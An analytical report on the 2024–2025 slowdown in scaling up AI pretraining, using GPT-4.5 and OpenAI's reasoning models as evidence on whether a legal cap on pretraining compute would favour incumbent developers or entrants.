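# The 2024–2025 pretraining slowdown as evidence on competition under a pretraining cap

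## Base models, pretraining caps and why the slowdown resembles one

In autumn 2024, press reports began to claim that the leading developers of AI language models were getting disappointing returns from their largest training runs. Over the following year, those developers made much of their progress by training existing models further on problems with checkable answers and by letting models reason for longer before replying. A pretraining cap would legally limit the computing power a developer may spend on the first and usually largest stage of training. The slowdown put developers in a somewhat similar position without any law, so how they fared is imperfect evidence about whether a cap would let companies that already own strong models keep their lead or make it easier for rivals to catch them.

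### How developers build a language model

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict an enormous collection of text and other data one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result is a base model, or base for short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

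Post-training is all the training a developer applies to the base model after pretraining. The kind that matters most here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can often check the answer.

Developers can also scale inference, which is the running of a finished model. Inference scaling means using more computing power each time the model answers, for instance to let it write out a long chain of reasoning first. The "reasoning models" of 2024 and 2025 combine this with RL, which trains them to reason at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference scaling, while earlier ones came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

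A company without a strong base model can sometimes avoid the cost of making one. It can take an open-weight model, whose owner has published its parameters (the numbers set by training), and train it further. It can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the best models, because it needs an existing model to learn from. But it can spread their abilities quickly, even when their parameters are private.

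### Why bigger runs used to be a safe bet

Developers kept scaling up pretraining because they could forecast the result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data and computing power. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent at any point on the curve, so each further 5 per cent cut required adding twice as many parameters as the one before.

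A later version of the law makes the shrinking gains easy to see. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 and found that the original fit was faulty. Their corrected version reads

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no amount of scale removes. The other two shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

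Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training data. Pretraining it costs about 10^22 FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), and the formula gives a loss of 2.13. Make both the model and the dataset ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the computing power, and the loss falls to 1.96. Another hundredfold increase brings it to 1.88. The second step buys less than half as much as the first and costs a hundred times more. (The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest models behind the formula had somewhat over 16 billion parameters.)

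Loss does not directly measure usefulness, and a small fall in it can matter a good deal. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was one of Kaplan's co-authors, gives a made-up example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Even on these generous numbers, each further 20 points requires a model that costs ten times as much. A large training run can therefore disappoint even if the scaling law holds. The developer may have reached the point where the next improvement costs more than it is worth, which is one way to interpret GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of February 2025.

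### A ceiling and a freeze

Capped-base competition is competition in which pretraining scale has stopped growing and developers improve their models by other means. A law could bring it about in two ways, with very different consequences for developers who are behind.

One is a common ceiling: a limit on pretraining that still lets firms below it train new bases up to it. The other is a freeze, a limit set below the level of existing bases, which their owners keep and others may not match with equal compute. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

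In a hypothetical case, Firm A has trained a base model with 10^26 FLOP and Firm B has trained one with 10^25. Chips then become cheap enough that each firm can afford a run ten times the size of its last.

| Rule | Firm A's largest base | Firm B's largest base | A's advantage in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | tenfold |
| Common ceiling at 10^26 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | none |
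| Freeze at 10^25 | 10^26 FLOP, already trained | 10^25 FLOP | tenfold |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) provides the theory behind the first two rows. Falling costs have an access effect, which lets more firms reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each firm get more from the same budget. Without a ceiling, the fall in costs that brings a follower up to the leader's old level also moves the leader to a higher one. A ceiling weakens the performance effect for firms that have reached it but leaves the access effect unchanged, so followers narrow the gap.

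Their ceiling is on performance, however, and the one in the table is on compute. That difference somewhat favours A, because under a compute ceiling both firms can go on finding better training methods, and A may keep its own secret. A common ceiling therefore gives the other firm room to catch up but doesn't guarantee that it will. Pilz and colleagues also allow that a leader can entrench itself after its technical advantage has gone, for instance by building its model into products that customers find hard to leave.

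Under the freeze, no amount of money lets B buy a base like A's, so B can catch up only by inventing better pretraining methods. Suppose it finds methods with a compute-equivalent gain of ten, meaning that without them it would have needed ten times the compute for the same benefit. B's permitted run would then match A's old base. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.68 a year. At that rate, B would take about four and a half years to make up a tenfold handicap. He guesses that the pace is now nearer fourfold a year, which would cut the wait to under two years, but his guess also includes hardware improvements, and cheaper hardware doesn't help under a limit counted in FLOP. A freeze might therefore slowly turn into a common ceiling, but the law would protect A's advantage for as long as it lasted.

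The value of that advantage depends on what happens after pretraining. If RL adds the same amount to any base model, A keeps its original lead. If stronger base models also learn more from the same RL, A's lead grows. If RL can lift any adequate base model to roughly the same level, A's protected base model loses most of its value.

The slowdown resembles the common ceiling much more closely than the freeze, because smaller developers were still allowed to train a base model as large as OpenAI's. Evidence from the period therefore bears fairly directly on a ceiling, but it bears on a freeze only by showing how much a good base model is worth.

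### Two predictions

This report calls a developer an incumbent if it already owned a frontier-level base model in September 2024, and an entrant if it did not. There are reasonable arguments on both sides about which group a stall in pretraining helps.

The argument that a pretraining cap favors incumbents starts with RL's dependence on the base model. RL can only reinforce good attempts if the model makes some, and a stronger base model makes them more often and on harder problems. Every later gain builds on the base, so if nobody is producing better bases, the firms with the best existing ones should get the most out of every new technique and stay ahead.

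Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. He thought that several companies could now produce such models "as long as they're starting from a strong pretrained model". He treated that base model as a requirement for entry, which DeepSeek had evidently met, and expected the crowding at the front to be temporary for a different reason. RL of this kind was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and many firms could afford that. Once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions on RL, he expected the field to thin out again. Amodei headed an incumbent and advocated stricter controls on chip exports to China, and both interests are reasons to discount his confidence that the crowding would end "rapidly", but others can check his factual claim that a strong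 base model is necessary.

Nicholas Caputo (2025) made the opposing prediction in the same months, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He considers what happens to the industry if scaling up pretraining is no longer worthwhile. He uses "pretraining frontier" for the highest level of capability that scaling pretraining alone can reach under current resource constraints. If the leading developers are stuck at that level, he expects others to reach it too.

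Lack of compute has been a main obstacle for newcomers. Caputo argues that the price of reaching the frontier may fall quickly, because leaders already there no longer need to buy so many of the chips best suited to pretraining, and chips keep improving. New companies then build their own base models, and researchers leave the incumbents to found laboratories because they see a chance to pull ahead. A technology giant can justify putting billions into one developer when scaling laws make the return predictable, but if progress depends on uncertain breakthroughs, investors would rather make smaller bets on many firms. He adds that followers had already been matching the leaders' releases within a few months or years.

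Caputo expects the frontier to become crowded only if alternatives such as reasoning improve some abilities but leave general capability roughly where it was. If new methods make it easy to get well past the frontier, he expects incumbents to keep their leads.

Caputo also described how his prediction could fail even with pretraining stalled. Another scarce good, such as chips specialised for inference, might replace pretraining chips. If better answers come from using more compute on each answer, the companies with the most compute keep their advantage, whatever has happened to base models. Developers can also use compute to produce training data, by having existing models generate worked solutions and training new models on them. In time, they might even use compute to produce research, if AI systems come to do enough of it. Caputo suspected that incumbents would look for such new forms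 of scaling, because scaling is predictable and rewards the resources they already have. But he noted that OpenAI was already facing competition in inference scaling from DeepSeek and Google DeepMind.

The evidence goes against the step about chip prices, since chips did not fall idle when pretraining stopped growing. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies short of chips and cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Microsoft was planning to invest $80 billion in data centres that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion. The compute that might have gone into larger base models went into running models and into experiments, which is much closer to Caputo's counter-case than to his main prediction. Crowding could still happen through cheaper methods and ideas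 that leak. Caputo points out that DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's first reasoning model within a few months.

### The slowdown as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, events rather than a researcher set up the comparison. It needs a change that the subjects did not choose, differences in how the change affects them, and measurable outcomes. The slowdown meets some of these requirements better than others.

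The change has a fairly clear start on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits large-scale RL for the model's ability to work through a chain of reasoning, and reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. The end of the window is less clear, but the end of 2025 is a reasonable choice because new data centres were then coming into service that would make much larger pretraining runs practical again.

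The comparison with a cap is weakest on whether developers chose the change. They did not choose all of it. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had, by his estimate, around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, and no one could have built the missing data centres quickly. But developers also held back because RL was, for a time, a far cheaper way to get comparable gains. A company that stops enlarging its base models because it has found a better option will tend to look healthier than one that a regulator has stopped. RL was also new. If Amodei was right about the early part of the RL curve, entrants may have done well in this period because everyone was a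 beginner at RL, and a cap imposed years later would not recreate that.

The second requirement, that the change affect subjects differently, is partly met. The stall in pretraining reached the whole industry, so there is no untouched group to compare with, but developers differed in what they owned when it began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly incumbents, and Caputo names them as the three leaders whose pretraining had reportedly stalled. DeepSeek is an entrant. By Amodei's account, it trained V3, the base under R1, in November and December 2024, after the window had opened. Cursor and Cognition, which make programming tools, are also entrants, but they depend more on other firms because they trained their models on top of those firms' bases.

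Two large companies are hard to classify. Meta released Llama 3, an open-weight model, in 2024, and Caputo cites it as a case of a follower catching up with the leaders. That would narrowly make Meta an incumbent by September, though a stricter definition of "frontier-level" would exclude it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, soon had compute on an incumbent's scale, whether or not its base model was frontier-level in September 2024. Transformer describes its Colossus site in Memphis as the only single data centre thought large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Some observers suggested that xAI had completed such a run, while other estimates put its largest closer to 10^26. Either way, xAI was still scaling up pretraining while others paused, so the condition that the comparison is meant to study only partly applied to it. A finding that reverses when Meta or xAI is moved to the other group is weak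 evidence.

Outcomes are the easiest part to observe, since test scores, prices and release dates are public. The base models behind them are harder to study because many developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models. Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute went into a base model, or even infer which one a product uses.

Incumbents had both strong bases and large amounts of compute, so if they stayed ahead, their success would fit the argument that everything depends on the base and Caputo's counter-case about inference compute equally well. Companies that lacked that combination are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. xAI had the chips before its base was proven, while Cursor and Cognition could borrow a base but had never pretrained one at the frontier.

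## GPT-4.5 and the reports of weak returns from larger runs

Much of the talk about a stall in pretraining goes back to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion during development and released on 27 February 2025. Before then, outsiders knew about the model mainly through anonymous sources in news reports.

### The reports of late 2024

In early November 2024, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes their article at length. Employees who had used Orion thought it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One thought it might not beat previous models at coding. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected something significantly better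 than the last flagship model.

Other outlets most often repeated the detail that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20 per cent of its training. (*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the coverage, gives the figure as a quarter.) Dataconomy (2024) took this to mean that the remaining 80 per cent would add little, since models improve fastest early on. But if the whole run used about ten times GPT-4's compute, as outside estimates suggest, a fifth of it was twice GPT-4's compute. Matching GPT-4 by then is roughly what one would expect, and we can't tell from it whether the rest of the run fell short.

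Reuters and Bloomberg followed within days. In the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three unnamed people who described delays and disappointing results at several laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told them on the record that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. However, he was no longer an insider, having left OpenAI earlier that year, and he was not neutral, because his new company was working on an alternative.

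Bloomberg's article, which NDTV republished, had the most detail. Two people said Orion had finished a first round of training in September and had missed OpenAI's targets. In late summer it was still doing badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Two more said Anthropic was having trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, the planned largest model in a family whose smaller models the company had already updated. One of them said the trained model beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

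The companies' public statements addressed few of these details. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with its progress on Gemini. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Altman then posted "There is no wall". Anthropic had removed wording about 3.5 Opus from parts of its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision to show only available models. Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic still planned to release the model but would not commit to a date. He also said he was betting that scaling would continue, though he wasn't certain. Google soon had better evidence of progress than its statement. Platformer noted that an experimental Gemini model went straight to the top of a prominent leaderboard the day after Bloomberg's article appeared.

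In December, the *Wall Street Journal* published a longer history of the project, which it described as OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the Journal as reporting at least two large training runs, and a cost of around half a billion dollars for a run of that size. According to the parts of the account reproduced in Fanatical Futurist (2025), Microsoft had expected to see the model around mid-2024. A trial run in mid-2023, which OpenAI called Arrakis, went slowly and convinced researchers that they needed more varied data.

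These accounts broadly agree, but some of the same people may have spoken to several outlets, so they can't be counted as four independent confirmations. They also describe an unfinished product, since OpenAI was still post-training Orion in November and did not release it for another three months.

### GPT-4.5 as released

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size or the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Epoch based its estimate partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying the three low figures gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well within that range. Epoch thinks the run lasted from about May to September 2024. Bloomberg's sources also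 said the first round of training ended in September, so the two accounts may not be independent.

The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded from leaked data that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the previous generation of chip, for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. Together with the figures above, these numbers put GPT-4.5's training compute at between 4.5 and 21 times GPT-4's, and tenfold is near the middle of that range.

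OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), compares the model with GPT-4o, the cheaper general-purpose model ChatGPT was then using, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
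| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed. Its largest gain in points was in mathematics, and its gain in factual knowledge was nearly as large. It scored far higher than the reasoning model o3-mini on factual knowledge, but well below it in mathematics and fixing software. In OpenAI's own comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 57 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of question. That preference is real but modest for a model with perhaps ten times the compute.

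GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to use. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists launch-day developer prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10. Even o1, OpenAI's large reasoning model, cost only $15 and $60, though reasoning models also write many more tokens per answer. In the first week, only developers and subscribers paying $200 a month could use GPT-4.5 because, Altman said, the company didn't have enough computing capacity for everyone else (Fortune, 2025).

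OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, which developers use to build on its models. On 14 April it announced that it would remove the model on 14 July, less than five months after its release. According to a TechCrunch report carried by Ammon News, a spokesperson said that the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance in key areas "at a much lower cost", and that OpenAI wanted to prioritise building future models. OpenAI told VentureBeat that ChatGPT users would keep GPT-4.5 for the time being. After GPT-5 arrived in August, customers complained in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that GPT-4.5 had gone from ChatGPT too.

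### Whether the model fell below the trend

A run can disappoint even when the scaling law holds, so "weak returns" could mean either that GPT-4.5 improved less than earlier models implied for a run of its size, or that it improved about as much as expected but cost too much.

OpenAI's staff maintain that GPT-4.5 improved by the expected amount. On launch day, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all its previous ones, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for another tenfold step. In April 2025, Altman discussed the training run with three of the people who worked on it. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes parts of the conversation, including a remark that loss on unseen text still falls predictably. The speakers said the best text for measuring this loss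 was OpenAI's internal code, because they could be sure the model had never seen it.

OpenAI published no loss figures that would let anyone check this, and it had a product to sell. In the same conversation, OpenAI's naming convention is described: each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase is half a step, which fits the name 4.5. This weakens the most common complaint about Orion, because the employees who found its gain small beside the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were comparing a tenfold increase with a hundredfold one.

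The scaling formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the difference. If model and dataset grow in equal proportion, increasing compute from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP cuts the loss by 0.117, and increasing it again to 10^26 cuts the loss by a further 0.031, about a quarter as much. Bloomberg's sources made a fairer comparison, with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which by the same convention is also a tenfold increase in compute. The formula implies that GPT-4.5 should have gained about two-thirds as much as GPT-4 did over GPT-3.5. Because the formula comes from much smaller models, only the ratios are useful here, but they suggest that a run exactly on trend would have disappointed people who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4's.

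Test scores provide a check that doesn't rely on OpenAI's claims about loss. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that, among models above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute goes with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. GPT-4.5 scored almost 18 points more than GPT-4o on a test that OpenAI labels "GPQA", without specifying Diamond. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5's chips ran at about 40 per cent of their rated speed, it used between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of those ranges implies that GPT-4.5 used about twelve times as much compute and should have gained 13 points, while the extremes imply gains of 5 to 21 points. These rough estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or somewhat above it.

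GPT-4.5 also used newer training methods, which should have raised its score even without more chips, and any gain credited to those methods can't be credited to scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow adjusts for this when comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 by assuming that better methods make compute four times as productive each year. Over two years, that turns a tenfold increase in compute into an effective 160-fold one, so a much larger improvement should be expected. The problem is smaller in the comparison with GPT-4o, which already had some of the newer methods.

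A shortfall is most plausible in coding. GPT-4.5 gained only about 7 points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's poor coding partly on a shortage of code to train on. You, an analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. He was guessing at what OpenAI thought, but the early reports on coding have still held up better than the broader claim that scaling had stopped working.

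Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, published *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* a couple of weeks before the release. He took the name GPT-4.5 as a sign that Orion had failed, since OpenAI would surely have called a success GPT-5. He was probably right that the company had hoped for more, and Epoch also thinks that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. But a model can fall short of its developer's hopes and still perform as the scaling law predicts, and the compute estimates are consistent with the more modest name.

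By February 2025, labs had an alternative to larger pretraining runs in reasoning models such as o1. Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer before Chen, argued in a thread quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* that because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He added that pretraining wasn't dead. Aaron Levie, who runs the business software company Box, disagreed that returns were diminishing at all. Box had found GPT-4.5 about 20 per cent better at extracting information from large collections of data, and Levie thought that banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for such an improvement, though OpenAI was asking for 15 to 30 times more.

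Claude 3.5 Opus is harder to judge. Bloomberg's source said the model improved less than its size warranted, which sounds more like a real departure from the trend. But the complaint was also about the cost of running the model, it came from one anonymous person, and there are no published scores to check it against.

### Why developers stopped enlarging their bases

The explanation given most often in the reports was a shortage of data. OpenAI's researchers told The Information that most public text was already in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that the company set up a team to work on the problem and trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1, though one employee worried that this would make the new model resemble the old ones. The best evidence is an on-the-record statement in the April conversation, where a member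 of the GPT-4.5 team said that with this model OpenAI had become "much more data bound" in some respects, after years in which compute was the main limit.

A general shortage of text probably didn't spoil the GPT-4.5 run. lennxa guesses in *GPT-4.5* that OpenAI got its tenfold increase in compute by making the model five times larger and the dataset only twice as large. In the Besiroglu formula, that gives almost the same loss as increasing both by the same factor. The formula assumes that the extra data is as good as the old, so this result doesn't rule out a shortage of particular kinds of data, such as difficult code. The formula does suggest that the shortage of text would do more damage to later, larger runs.

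Chips also limited the size of training runs. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in April that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so the company had to train it across several. The systems were at the edge of what his team could keep running. A larger run would have been even harder. Transformer calculates that repeating GPT-4's run at a hundred times the scale would take about 800,000 H100s for months, which is more than You's estimate of all the chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

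But OpenAI did not put most of its compute into the largest run it could manage. Epoch estimates that it spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, based on leaked documents that included projections for the last quarter. Estimates for GPT-4.5's final run range from about 3 per cent of that to less than a quarter. Much of the rest went on experiments and other models. Having too few chips in one place explains why OpenAI did no run far larger than GPT-4.5, but not why it did so little with the model it had.

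The cost of serving the model explains more of that. Every answer from a larger model takes more computation, and OpenAI was very short of chips. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Altman described the company as "out of GPUs". Removing GPT-4.5 from the API freed chips for other work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relays a similar judgement from the *Journal*'s report two months before the release, that the gains did not justify the cost of running Orion. Epoch is less sure how much serving costs mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled the model into a smaller, cheaper one.

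The last explanation is that developers had found a better use for their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest version. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling the small post-training budget improved performance at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies from test to test, but even a threefold saving would have made another giant pretraining run hard to justify.

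Chen said that OpenAI had been pursuing reasoning for one and a half to two years, and that this was part of the reason for the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The work therefore began in 2023, well before Orion's main run, so disappointing results from Orion can't have prompted it, though they may well have made it more urgent.

### Forced or chosen

OpenAI lacked the chips and data centres to follow GPT-4.5 with a run ten times larger in 2025. It could have spent the year training GPT-4.5 to reason, but it put the effort into smaller models instead, and its next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that RL requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and that competition, notably from Anthropic in coding, left OpenAI little time.

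Developers paused partly by choice, so their results are a fair guide to a legal cap only while RL stays cheap. Epoch expected that period to be short, citing an estimate that the compute developers used for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from $2 million, that pace reaches $200 million in eight months, at which point RL costs as much as the pretraining run did and larger base models start to look attractive again. Developers could then resume scaling up pretraining, which a cap would prevent. The slowdown therefore resembles the first year or so of a cap, when the cap would hurt developers least.

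The cause of the slowdown also affects how to interpret an entrant's catching up. If a shortage of chips was holding everyone back, it should have held back smaller companies most, so an entrant that did well anyway had overcome a handicap. If the leaders were spending their money on RL because it was cheap, the entrant's success owes more to the low price of RL. If the cause was a lack of good data, a cap that forbids runs too large for the available data would take little away from anyone.

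GPT-4.5 is some evidence against the view that the company with the best base model wins. OpenAI pretrained it with perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute, yet within months was steering developers towards cheaper models. The evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI predicted at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but never released a reasoning model that it said was built on GPT-4.5. Epoch also suggests that developers may use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. If so, a base model that is too expensive to sell could still help its owner, and a pretraining cap would protect that advantage.

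## OpenAI's reasoning models on an older base

OpenAI had an unusually large base model in GPT-4.5, but its main models in 2025 seem to have been built on a smaller, older one. Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the base model of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They therefore attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. If they are right, OpenAI came closer than any other incumbent to working under a pretraining cap.

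### Which base the models used

OpenAI has not confirmed the claim. It keeps the base models of its products secret, and its employees have revealed little about them. One employee, quoted in *o4*, said that o1 draws on the knowledge in "a GPT-4 scale model". That is consistent with GPT-4o and makes a much larger base unlikely, but other models are also that size.

GPT-4.1, the cheaper model that replaced GPT-4.5 for developers, provides another piece of evidence. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview, Michelle Pokrass, who worked on the model's post-training, said that the two small versions had new bases, while the standard version got a "mid-train". This means that OpenAI trained an existing base further on newer data. GPT-4o is the obvious candidate for that base.

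*Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses knowledge cutoffs and prices to infer which base each reasoning model was built on. A base's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends, so a reasoning model with a different cutoff probably has a different base. Price is a rough guide to size, because larger models cost more to run. The group's best guess is that OpenAI built the o3 it previewed in December 2024 on GPT-4o and the o3 it released in April 2025 on GPT-4.1, which would help explain why their test scores differed so much.

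The available evidence doesn't settle which base model o3 uses. The online discussion *What is o3's base model?* notes that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini share a knowledge cutoff in late 2023, but also that OpenAI's small models may have their own bases, in which case they would reveal little about o3. The AI Futures Project expected GPT-5 to be built on GPT-4.5 or a new base of similar size. That now looks wrong, because Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

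The two accounts of o3 may not conflict. If GPT-4.1 is a refreshed GPT-4o, both trace o3 to the same pretraining run. If GPT-4.1 is a new, smaller model, SemiAnalysis is wrong about the lineage, but OpenAI still made progress without a larger base, and a cap on pretraining compute would restrict the size of the base. The claim of an older base is weakest for the later GPT-5 models, because some analysts who test what each version knows about recent events think the base changed with GPT-5.2.

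Analysts also disagree about why OpenAI stayed with an old base. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) blame technical trouble. They write in *TPUv7* that since GPT-4o, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that it then deployed broadly for a new frontier model. GPT-4.5 was a full-scale run, so this claim holds only if GPT-4.5 counts as unsuccessful or narrowly deployed. Epoch AI puts more weight on choice. If technical trouble was the main reason, OpenAI was closer to the position of a company under a cap, because it could not easily have had a better base.

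### How RL turned a base into o1 and o3

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains the basic procedure. The model gets a problem whose answer is known, perhaps from a mathematics competition, and writes anywhere from a few to hundreds of complete attempts. A program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and the score may also reflect things like formatting. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer repeats this over a large set of problems.

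Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The adjustment favours the reasoning that led to those two successes. If all eight attempts fail, there is no successful reasoning to favour, and if all eight succeed, the model has little left to learn from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve, and these problems have to get harder as the model improves.

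OpenAI reported that o1 learned through RL to notice and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the first wasn't working, so nobody has to write these strategies by hand. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as a search within the model's own chain of thought, with no separate search program directing it.

In its launch announcement for o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude, and that performance was still clearly improving. OpenAI also used RL to teach the model when to search the web, run a program or examine part of an image. As Patel and AJ describe it, the model writes a special marker that triggers the tool, receives the result as text and continues reasoning. The training problems have to be hard enough to require the tool, or the model may never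 learn to use it.

Tools made a large practical difference. In an interview reported in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, the OpenAI researcher who led work on o1 admitted that it was mostly good at puzzles and was more a demonstration than a useful product. He began to trust reasoning models only with o3, and thought of GPT-5 as more or less "o3.1".

This kind of training needs material that developers can't collect from the internet. Kourabi and Patel report that specialist companies build imitation websites for models to practise on, often for about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies it has spent several million dollars on them. They believe OpenAI spends more than its rivals on this type of training data. OpenAI's spending on post-training grew even though its base model may not have changed.

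### What longer reasoning adds

Inference scaling adds to the gains from RL. Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a model can answer the same question many times and pick the most common or most promising answer.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME show how quickly inference grows when a model raises its score by answering each problem many times. o1 averaged 74 per cent with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and using a scoring system to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93 per cent. The first nine points required 64 times as much inference, and the next ten required a further increase of about 16 times.

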